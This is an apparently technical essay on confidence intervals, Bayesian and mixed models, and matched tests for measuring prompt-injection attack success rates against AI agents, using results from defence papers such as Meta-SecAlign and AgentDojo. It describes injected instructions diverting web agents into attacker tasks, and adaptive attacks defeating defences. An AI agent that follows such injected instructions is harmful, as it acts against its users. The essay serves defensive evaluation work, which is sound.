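Thulin showed that, for large n, the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. With forty trials, that is 2.5 percentage points. In the table, the extra width is close to this figure for mid-range counts but almost disappears for counts near zero.

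He also calculated that, to get an interval five points wide on average, an evaluator needs about 40 more trials with Clopper-Pearson than with the Jeffreys interval, for any true rate from 5% to 95%. At a true rate of 5%, Clopper-Pearson needs 329 trials in total. Its coverage guarantee therefore adds about one cell's worth of trials to the seven that the Jeffreys interval would need.

### Average coverage or worst-case coverage

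Agresti and Coull (1998) made the best-known case against exact intervals in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*. They argue that most people who use a 95% interval think of 95% as its average coverage over many problems with different true rates, not as its minimum coverage. They therefore averaged coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. The exact interval's mean coverage was 97.3% for samples of 30 and 96.9% for samples of 50, while the Wilson interval's was 95.2% for both.

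With 50 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage was between 93% and 97% for 94% of true rates, compared with 62% for the exact interval. The Wilson interval's coverage fell below 90% for only 0.3% of true rates. Agresti and Coull conclude that it is inappropriate to treat the exact method as the best one for practical use. Brown and colleagues call the exact method "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on strict coverage.

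Coverage averaged over true rates is a poor guide for someone whose agent has a fixed, low rate. The Wilson interval's coverage dips at some true rates near zero, where a well-defended agent's rate is likely to be, but these dips barely affect the average. With forty trials, coverage is below 90% for true rates between 0.26% and 0.44%, which is almost a fifth of the range below 1%. Because rates near zero matter for attacks on a defended agent, minimum coverage is a useful measure there. Thulin reports the argument that it is a poor measure because the minimum tends to occur in an uninteresting part of the range, which may be true for an opinion poll.

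Agresti and Coull anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their calculation with true rates concentrated around 10% and got similar results. But only about 0.1% of the weight in that calculation was on true rates below 1%, so it hardly tests the rates in dispute.

The objection is correct about coverage, but it matters little for claims that an agent is safe. Those claims depend on the upper limit of the attack success rate, and the Wilson interval's misses near zero come from its lower limit. For up to four successful attacks in forty, the upper limits of the Wilson and exact intervals differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the exact interval guarantees coverage with little change to the upper limit.

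The choice of interval matters more for a claim that an attack works. After one success in forty, the lower limit on the true success rate is 0.44% with the Wilson interval but only 0.06% with the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. The exact interval is the better choice when a claim relies on the lower limit and successes are rare.

### Shorter intervals that keep the guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson interval limits the error in each tail to 2.5%. Garthwaite and colleagues note that no other method meeting this requirement gives shorter intervals on average. Shorter exact intervals are possible only if the total error of 5% can be divided unequally between the tails.

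Several methods do this. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval uses the division that makes the interval shortest, as *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) explains in a short review. Blaker's interval (2000) always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) derives Blaker's interval from a different theory of inference and calls it a significant improvement on Clopper-Pearson.

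These methods have some odd properties, which Thulin considers serious enough to rule them out. The 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval may extend outside the 95% one, and Blaker's method sometimes gives two separate ranges. A more practical drawback in safety work is that these methods limit only the combined risk of two errors, an upper limit that is too low and a lower limit that is too high. If a reader looks only at the upper limit of a 95% interval, the risk that it is too low may be more than 2.5%.

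Garthwaite and colleagues propose a compromise for evaluators who find Clopper-Pearson too wide but want a definite standard. Coverage may fall below the stated level at individual true rates, but its average between one jump in coverage and the next must not fall below that level for either tail. The Wilson interval fails this test. One method that passes is the mid-p interval, which counts only half the probability of the observed count when computing each tail. For zero successes in forty, its upper limit is 7.2% instead of 8.8%. However, an agent with a true rate just above 7.2% has a 5% chance of completing all forty trials without a successful attack and receiving an interval entirely below that rate, twice the risk that Clopper-Pearson would allow.

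Some benchmarks give partial credit, so their scores are not all zeros and ones. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the Gaffke interval for these. Like Clopper-Pearson, it has guaranteed coverage at every sample size, and the two intervals are identical when every score is 0 or 1.

### No successes in forty trials

The result that a developer most wants to report is that no attack succeeded. The observed rate is then 0%, and all the useful information is in the upper limit, which is easy to derive. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, each attack fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n fail is

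P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 67% chance of producing a clean cell of forty. With a true rate of 5%, the chance is still 13%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 40 this gives 7.2%. Any higher true rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For forty trials, it gives 7.5%. The rule is always slightly cautious: it overestimates p because −ln(1 − p) is larger than p and 3 is larger than 2.996.

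The two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for this error, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the limit rises to 8.8%. Agresti and Coull give the corresponding approximation as 3.69/n. The Wilson limit after zero successes is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is also 8.8% for forty trials. With no successes in 46 or more trials, the Wilson limit is higher than the exact limit, so the exact interval is shorter.

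By symmetry, if an agent completes all of forty user tasks, the one-sided lower bound on its utility is 92.8%.

### How many clean trials a bound requires

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials, all without a successful attack, that an evaluator needs to support a given upper bound:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Upper bound to support | Clean trials, one-sided 95% | Clean trials, two-sided 95% |
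|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 2% | 149 | 183 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

Forty trials with no successful attack can support a claim that the attack success rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take more trials than three full passes of AgentDojo provide.

These minimums apply only if no attack succeeds. With one success, a one-sided bound of 5% requires 93 trials instead of 59. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% is five times safer than the bound requires, but at least one of 59 attacks will still succeed 45% of the time. An evaluator who wants a reasonable chance of demonstrating a 5% bound should therefore plan for more than 59 trials.

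The number of task pairs must also be fixed before the run. Suppose a developer tests an agent whose true attack success rate is 7.2% on forty task pairs, then repeatedly makes a change that has no effect and tests the agent on forty new pairs. Each test has a 5% chance of showing zero successful attacks. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such result is 40%, and reporting only that result would give a bound without guaranteed coverage.

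### When to report a one-sided bound

A one-sided bound is appropriate when only one direction of error matters to the decision. A company that will deploy an agent if its attack success rate is below 10% needs only an upper bound, because a lower limit of 0.1% or 1% would lead to the same decision. The company can then use the full 5% error allowance for the upper bound. A two-sided interval is better for describing a cell or comparing it with others, because readers may care about either limit.

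The evaluator must choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the results, since switching afterwards breaks the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator plans to use two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals but reports the one-sided bound of 7.2% whenever a cell has no successes. If the true rate is 7.3%, a cell has no successes 4.8% of the time, and the reported bound is then too low. Seven or more attacks succeed 2.4% of the time, and the two-sided interval then lies above the true rate. In total, the reported results exclude the true rate about 7% of the time, although the evaluator labels them all as 95%.

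Evaluators shouldn't calculate a one-sided bound by putting z = 1.645, the one-sided value, into the Wilson formula. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wilson bound out of his comparison because it performs very poorly. After zero successes in forty, the Wilson upper bound is 6.3%, but an agent with a true rate just above that would have zero successes in forty 7.3% of the time, not 5%. The exact bound is just as easy to calculate in this case.

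### Exact intervals in a defence paper

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for a method of training models to ignore injected instructions. It compares Llama 3.3 70B without a defense, trained with an earlier method called SecAlign, and trained with the new method. One of its benchmarks, WASP, runs 84 attacks on web-browsing agents and records whether each attack diverted the agent at any point and whether the agent finished the attacker's task.

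| Result | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, attacker's task finished | 2.4% (0.29% to 8.34%) | 1.2% (0.03% to 6.46%) | 0% (0% to 4.30%) |
| WASP, agent diverted | 20.2% (12.25% to 30.41%) | 4.8% (1.31% to 11.75%) | 1.2% (0.03% to 6.46%) |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% (12.56% to 17.17%) | 0% (0% to 0.39%) | 1.9% (1.13% to 2.98%) |
| AgentDojo, utility | 59.8% (49.35% to 69.63%) | 6.2% (2.30% to 12.98%) | 84.5% (75.78% to 91.08%) |

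The paper's introduction says that Meta-SecAlign reduces the rate of finished attacks on WASP to 0%, but the intervals show that this result establishes little. The three rates in the first row are two, one and no successes out of 84, and a true rate of 3% would be consistent with all of them. The undefended agent finished the attacker's task so rarely that a defence could hardly improve on it. The second row is much better evidence, because the undefended agent was diverted in 17 of the 84 attacks and the agent trained with Meta-SecAlign in only one.

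The two zeros in the table also have very different upper limits, 4.30% for 84 attacks and 0.39% for AgentDojo's 949. SecAlign's result on AgentDojo is the most secure in the table by attack success alone, but that agent completed only about 6 of 97 user tasks. Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign had trained the model to ignore the last instruction it received, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request, and that the model then produced no output. An upper limit on attack success should therefore be reported with the utility figure, because an agent that does nothing is unlikely to carry out an attack.

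The intervals have a minor flaw because Chen and colleagues reconstructed the number of successes from percentages rounded to one decimal place. This is harmless for 84 attacks, where each success adds 1.2 points. The reported zeros are also exact, since even one success in 1,000 would have appeared as 0.1%. But on TaskTracker, a benchmark with 31,134 samples, a reported rate of 0.2% could mean anything from 47 to 77 successes. Rounding alone therefore spans 0.15% to 0.25%, nearly all of the printed interval of 0.15% to 0.26%. Other evaluators can easily avoid this uncertainty by publishing their counts.

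All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance, so the guarantee applies only to attacks like them. The adaptive attacker in *SecPO* defeated Meta-SecAlign far more often.

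## Bayesian intervals and models that share data between cells

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent may want to know the probability that the agent's attack success rate is below 5%. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, unlike a confidence interval, but the analyst must first state how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

### From a prior to a posterior

That initial statement is the prior, a probability distribution over the true rate p. For a proportion, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

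p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If x attacks succeed in n independent trials, the binomial probability of that result is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which only adds the exponents:

p^(a + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

This is the density of another beta distribution, Beta(a + x, b + n − x), called the posterior. The prior therefore works like a set of imaginary trials with a successes and b failures. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the posterior are the limits of a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the binomial model, p lies in this interval with probability 95%.

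Two priors are common when the analyst doesn't want to favour any particular rate. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives all rates equal weight. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a 14% probability to rates below 5%, compared with 5% under the uniform prior.

| Method | 0 successes in 40 | 4 successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.06% to 8.6% | 4.1% to 23.1% |
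| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.001% to 6.0% | 3.5% to 22.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.8% to 23.7% |

With four successes, the uniform prior gives almost exactly the Wilson interval, and the Jeffreys prior gives limits that differ from it by about one percentage point at either end. With no successes, the upper limit is 30% lower under the Jeffreys prior than under the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary success and the uniform prior adds a whole one, and this difference has a large effect when the data contain no successes.

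The choice of prior can change a decision. After a clean cell of forty, the probability that the true rate is below 5% is 88% under the uniform prior and 96% under the Jeffreys prior. A company that deploys an agent only when this probability is at least 95% would reject the agent under the uniform prior and accept it under the Jeffreys prior, even though the data are the same and both priors are meant to be neutral.

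Stronger priors have larger effects. Suppose a developer believes that its agent is very secure and chooses Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. After forty clean trials, the upper limit is 2.6%. This equals the exact limit for zero successes in 139 trials, so most of the apparent evidence comes from the prior. If four of the forty attacks succeed, the posterior mean is 3.6%, although the observed rate is 10%.

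The Jeffreys interval is also less conservative than the exact Clopper-Pearson interval by frequentist standards. An agent with a true rate just above 6.0% has an 8.2% chance of completing forty trials without a successful attack, in which case the Jeffreys interval lies below the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval limits that risk to 2.5%, and a uniform prior limits it to about 2.7%.

Both credible intervals for zero successes exclude 0%, because they leave out 2.5% of the posterior on each side. This exclusion is not evidence that some attack works. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval to 0% in this case.

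### Simulated evaluations with known rates

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for Bayesian methods in small evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which Miller's standard errors and the Wald interval rely. In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then computed intervals for each evaluation by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

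The CLT and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both had coverage close to the stated level at small sample sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single rate. This agrees with the advice of Brown and colleagues, and the choice between the two intervals matters little for an evaluator with one cell of forty.

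However, the Bayesian interval was guaranteed to do well in this experiment, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, which kept the uniform prior but used true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in these tests, though the excess shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

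They also tested fixed true rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. Because the uniform prior treats successes and failures alike, the result for 95% also applies to an attack success rate of 5%, but they tested no equivalent of a lower rate. A direct calculation for forty trials shows that when the true rate is just under 0.6%, the Bayesian interval's coverage falls to 79%, a deeper dip than the Wilson interval's 84%. As with the Wilson interval, the intervals that miss the true rate there overstate the risk.

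Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods more strongly for more complex designs. When questions are clustered, such as several about one passage of text, they give each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. Another parameter, estimated from the data, controls how much the clusters differ. In their simulations, only this model had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors had too little coverage when data were scarce.

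To compare two models that answered different questions, they draw a few thousand values from each model's posterior, subtract one set from the other, and take the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give the probability that one rate is higher. If 4 of 40 attacks succeed in one cell and 8 of 40 in another, the second cell's rate is higher with 89% probability under uniform priors, although the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. "Probably worse, but far from certain" is a fair summary of such data, and reporting only "not significant" would omit that the second cell is probably worse.

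When both models answered the same questions, they recommend a version that also estimates the correlation between the two sets of outcomes, which gives narrower intervals. The unpaired calculation is their simpler fallback. Their evidence is weaker for comparisons than for single rates because they left out the best frequentist competitor, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which is based on Wilson intervals. They acknowledge that it improves on the CLT for differences, but they excluded it because it is harder to implement and missing from standard software.

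### Borrowing strength from other cells

The intervals so far use data from only one or two cells. In a grid of 24 cells, this ignores a lot of relevant information. If a defence holds the attack success rate to about 10% in five languages, a rate of 30% in a sixth is surprising, and some of the excess may be luck.

Complete pooling treats all the languages as having the same rate and combines their trials, while no pooling analyses each language on its own. Partial pooling lies between the two. It estimates how much the languages' true rates differ and uses that to set how far each cell's estimate moves towards the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends partial-pooling models for agent evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. It claims stable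 estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

A simple model for a grid of languages and defences is

logit(p) = μ + language + defence + (language × defence) + task

The logit of a rate is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 for a rate of 50% and −2.2 for a rate of 10%, and it has no upper or lower limit, so the terms can be added without producing a rate below 0% or above 100%. The terms are as follows:

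- μ is the overall level.
- The language term is positive if attacks tend to succeed more often in that language, whatever the defence.
- The defence term is negative if the defence tends to work.
- The language × defence term is the interaction. It is positive if the defence helps less in that language than the other terms predict.
- The task term is positive for task pairs that are easy to attack. The model can separate it from the rest because the same task pairs appear in several cells.

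The model is "mixed" because it treats some terms as fixed numbers and others as random draws. The defence terms might be fixed. The language, interaction and task terms come from normal distributions with mean 0, and each of the three kinds has its own standard deviation σ. These standard deviations control the pooling. If σ for languages is very small, the model forces all languages to have nearly the same rate. If it is very large, the model estimates each language's rate almost separately.

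Here is a simplified case with one defence and no task term. The other languages put the typical rate at 10%, but in Swahili 12 of 40 attacks succeed, or 30%. On the log-odds scale the typical rate is −2.20 and the Swahili result is −0.85. The sampling variance of the Swahili figure is approximately

s² = 1/12 + 1/28 = 0.119

The partially pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two log-odds, and the weight on the Swahili data is

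w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

If σ is 0.5, w = 0.25/0.369 = 0.68. The estimate is 0.68 × (−0.85) + 0.32 × (−2.20) = −1.28, which is a rate of 21.7%. The 95% credible interval is 13.7% to 32.6%, compared with a Wilson interval of 18.1% to 45.4%. The model has narrowed the interval and moved the estimate towards the other languages, a movement called shrinkage.

Estimates shrink less in cells with more data. With 120 successes in 400 trials, the Swahili estimate would be 28.7%, because the other cells would have little effect on it. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, so a language with no successes in forty trials would get about 5.8%.

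### Shrinkage and the weak language

This calculation treated σ as known. A full model estimates σ from the data, but six languages provide only six values from which to judge how much languages vary, so the prior on σ matters. The next table repeats the Swahili calculation with other values of σ.

| σ for languages | Range containing 95% of languages' true rates | Estimate for Swahili (observed 30%) |
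|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4% to 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% to 14.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% to 22.8% | 21.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% to 44.1% | 27.1% |

In the first row, partial pooling makes a language in which nearly a third of attacks succeeded look as safe as the rest. This is a serious objection to using it in safety work, because multilingual tests are often run to find the one language in which a defence fails.

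It is easy to choose a small σ by accident. In two worked examples that compare ordinary question-answering benchmarks, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts about 95% of its probability on values of σ below 0.2. The prior did no visible harm there because each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, which was enough data to outweigh the prior. In a grid with forty trials per cell, the same prior could hide most of the Swahili problem.

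Shrinkage is useful because the worst cell in a large grid is partly the worst by chance. If all 24 cells had a true rate of 10%, there would still be about a 64% chance that at least one showed eight or more successes, a rate of 20% or higher. Reporting that cell's raw rate as a weakness of its language would be a mistake, and a partially pooled model corrects for it. The model shrinks estimates less when the data support real differences between languages, provided the prior allows σ to grow.

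An evaluator can check whether it does. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the model before fitting it and asks whether they look reasonable. If the simulated rates for nearly all languages fall between 8.4% and 11.9%, anyone who thinks a defence might work much less well in Swahili would find them unreasonable. The evaluator can also check the fitted model against the data. If the true Swahili rate were 11.0%, twelve or more successes in forty would occur only about 0.1% of the time, so the first row of the table fits the data poorly.

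Other remedies are to give low-resource languages their own average, or to draw the language terms from a distribution that allows occasional large outliers. The simplest protection is to print each cell's raw count and Wilson interval next to the pooled estimate. Readers can then see that pooling lowered an estimate from 30% (12 of 40) to 21.7%, and can question the change.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule needs more caution, since an interval can be wide simply because a cell is small. With a uniform prior, 4 successes in 40 give an interval of 4.1% to 23.1%, and 60 in 400 give 11.8% to 18.8%. Under this rule, the two rates would count as equivalent, yet the data are quite compatible with true rates of 6% and 15%. A claim of equivalence needs a stated margin, such as a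 difference of less than five percentage points.

### The dispute over priors

Any Bayesian result depends on a prior, so critics object that two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the choice of prior is at least explicit, so others can examine and criticise it. They also argue that a uniform prior is often hard to defend, because evaluators usually know something about how similar models did on similar tests and have no reason to ignore it. For most purposes they suggest mildly informative priors that the data can easily overturn.

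Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad uniform priors, so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. They note that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but that the best results require knowing the true distribution of rates, which evaluators rarely do.

For a published safety figure, the second position is more convincing, because the developer choosing the prior may also benefit from a low number. The Beta(1, 99) example shows how much a favourable prior could help the developer. Mildly informative priors are more defensible inside a model of many cells, because data from a few languages can't determine σ without some assumption. In both cases, an evaluator can repeat the analysis with a second reasonable prior, and if the conclusion changes, forty trials were too few to settle it.

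### Accuracy on these tasks and accuracy on tasks like them

The task term in the mixed model raises the question of what the evaluation is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The two can require different intervals even when the point estimate is the same.

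Suppose a fifth of all task pairs of some type are vulnerable, and attacks succeed half the time on those pairs and never on the others. The overall success rate is then 10%. An evaluator draws forty pairs, eight of which happen to be vulnerable, and runs each pair either once or ten times.

| Target | Standard error, 1 run per pair | Standard error, 10 runs per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these forty pairs | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
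| Rate on all such pairs | 4.7 points | 3.4 points |

Running the same forty pairs more times keeps making the first estimate more precise. But the standard error for all such pairs cannot fall below 3.2 points unless the evaluator adds new pairs.

The usual standard error is therefore too large for the fixed benchmark. NIST's summary of the report shows this with results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to the summary, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a difference found on forty particular task pairs may not hold on others.

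Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, the same family as the language-and-defence model above. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar estimates with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, and the result holds when the model is well specified. There are some ways to check this from the fitted model.

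Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On the task about small tables of data, they answered a given question fairly consistently but varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on each question in the other task, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. An evaluator with the budget for more trials should mostly add new questions to the first task, while repeated runs would be more useful than usual for the second.

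Repeated attempts at the same agent task can produce very similar results. Luettgau and colleagues analysed GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task and model. On most tasks, the models either failed or passed every attempt. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly, and a version that gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted much better. If attacks behave similarly, ten runs of one task pair provide little more information about the wider rate than a single run.

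### Choosing task pairs that tell models apart

If task pairs differ so much, a careful choice of forty might be worth more than a random forty. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, offers a way to choose. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Their model for the probability that a language model gives the safe response to an item is

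logit(P) = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. The item gives a² × P × (1 − P) of information about θ. If two items have the same discrimination, one that a model passes half the time gives about thirteen times as much information as one it passes 98% of the time. Most items therefore give little information about a model that nearly always behaves safely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks.

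Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested adaptive selection, in which a program picks each item according to the model's answers so far. They fitted item parameters on three quarters of the models and tested the selected items on the rest, over 20 random splits. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items the reduction was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, about 55 random items were as accurate as 25 adaptive ones.

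Good selection clearly helps in very small tests. But a cell of forty is near the size at which the advantage on a single benchmark disappears, so an evaluator shouldn't expect careful selection to make forty pairs as informative as several hundred.

Selection also needs earlier results from many models, and even 192 is few by the standards of human testing. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model separately to two halves of their cohort, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. Adding priors on the item parameters raised this to 68%, which supports using priors when data are scarce.

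Their results also show a limit of pooling. A single underlying "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variance between models. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. If a pooled model treated both as measures of one quality, good results on one would raise the estimate for the other, when they should lower it.

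An evaluator who selects informative items cannot use a Wilson interval around the raw success rate as an interval for the full benchmark's rate, because the selection deliberately leaves out items that are too easy or too hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues convert short-test scores into full-benchmark scores with a regression fitted on other models. They expect each new language or setting to need its own calibration, so a team testing an agent in Swahili for the first time would have no such regression to use.

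## Comparing two cells that ran the same task pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs the same forty task pairs against an agent in Swahili twice, once without a defence and once with one. Without the defence, 10 of the 40 attacks succeed, a rate of 25% with a Wilson interval of 14.2% to 40.2%. With it, 4 succeed, a rate of 10% with an interval of 4.0% to 23.1%. The observed rate drops by 15 percentage points. The intervals overlap, but they don't contain enough information to determine whether the drop could easily be chance.

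### Why overlap does not test a difference

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide to misinterpretations, lists this inference among the common errors. In its example, the 95% intervals of two independent estimates, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from "no difference" as the observed data if there is no difference. A later guide for ecologists, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, repeats the warning, so the error is evidently still common.

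The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two margins of error. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is significant at the 5% level when the estimates are 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart. Requiring the intervals to separate is like using a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

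Shorter intervals would fix this for independent samples. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap best approximates a 5% test. The calculation above gives nearly the same level, since 1.96/√2 = 1.39 is the multiplier for an 83% interval. In the Swahili example, the 84% Wilson intervals are 16.7% to 35.6% and 5.1% to 18.7%, which still overlap slightly.

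Separate 95% intervals show whether the difference between two independent samples is significant at the 0.05 level in two cases. If the intervals don't overlap, the p-value is below 0.05, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* explains for household health surveys. If one interval contains the other sample's estimate, the p-value is above 0.05. The Swahili example fits neither case, because the intervals overlap but each excludes the other cell's observed rate.

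The second rule also fails when the cells ran the same task pairs. Suppose 17 of 40 attacks succeed in one cell and 23 of 40 in the other. The Wilson intervals are 28.5% to 57.8% and 42.2% to 71.5%, so each contains the other cell's observed rate. But if every task pair on which the attack succeeded in the first cell also had a successful attack in the second, the difference is significant at the 5% level by the test below.

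### The exact McNemar test

In a matched comparison, every task pair has two outcomes, one in each cell. A two-by-two table counts the four possible combinations:

| | Attack succeeds with defence | Attack fails with defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without defence | a | b | a + b |
| Attack fails without defence | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The attack's success rate is (a + b)/n without the defence and (a + c)/n with it. The observed difference is therefore (b − c)/n, which depends only on the discordant pairs. The defence stopped the attack in b of these, and in the other c the attack succeeded only with the defence. The a pairs where the attack succeeded both times and the d pairs where it failed both times affect the two rates equally.

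Quinn McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses this fact. If the true rates are equal, a task pair is as likely to change in one direction as in the other. Each discordant pair is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the number that change in a given direction has a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½. The exact two-sided p-value is

p-value = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c), where X is binomial with b + c trials and probability ½

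with a maximum of 1.

The Swahili rates of 10/40 and 4/40 fix the difference b − c at six but leave several tables possible. In one, the four attacks that beat the defence had also succeeded without it, so a = 4, b = 6, c = 0 and d = 30. The chance of six heads in six tosses is 1/64, and doubling this gives a p-value of 0.031. In another, the defence stopped all ten attacks that had succeeded without it, but four others got through, so a = 0, b = 10, c = 4 and d = 26. The chance of four or fewer heads in fourteen tosses is 1,471/16,384, or 9.0%, and doubling this gives a p-value of 0.18.

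The two tables have the same rates and Wilson intervals, but only the first gives a significant difference. A paper that reports matched cells should therefore print b and c next to the rates, or publish the outcome of every task pair.

When a paper reports only the rates, a reader can still work out the range of possible p-values. On the 80 task pairs in *SecPO*, 7 attacks succeeded against its trained model and 9 against GPT-5.5. If both models ran the same pairs, the pairs on which their results differed split somewhere between 2–0 and 9–7, and the p-value is between 0.50 and 0.80. In *Meta-SecAlign*, 17 of 84 attacks diverted the undefended web agent and one diverted the defended agent. The split is either 16–0 or 17–1, and the p-value is below 0.001 in either case.

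Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report matched comparisons in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. They gave vision-language models the same 100 harmful requests, first as text alone and then with a blank image attached, and counted how many answers a classifier judged harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, blank image | Prevented by image | Caused by image | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
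| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.0000076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 1.00 |

The p-value for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 0.031, the same as in the first Swahili table, although Zhang and colleagues had 100 requests instead of 40. The exact test ignores concordant pairs, so sixty more requests with unchanged outcomes do not affect it. Publishing the counts also reveals changes that nearly cancel out in the rates. In the last row, eleven requests changed outcome with the image, although the rates are 14% and 13%.

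Some of those changes may not be caused by the image. Zhang and colleagues warn that their models were not deterministic even at temperature zero, so the same request can get a different answer when rerun. They therefore collected both sides of each comparison in a single job, so that drift between runs would not affect the result. An evaluator of agents could also run the undefended cell twice and count the task pairs whose outcomes differ.

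### The smallest difference that can pass

The following table gives the smallest splits that are significant at 5% in the exact test.

| Pairs that change against the trend | Smallest significant split | Exact p-value | Observed difference at n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 15 points |
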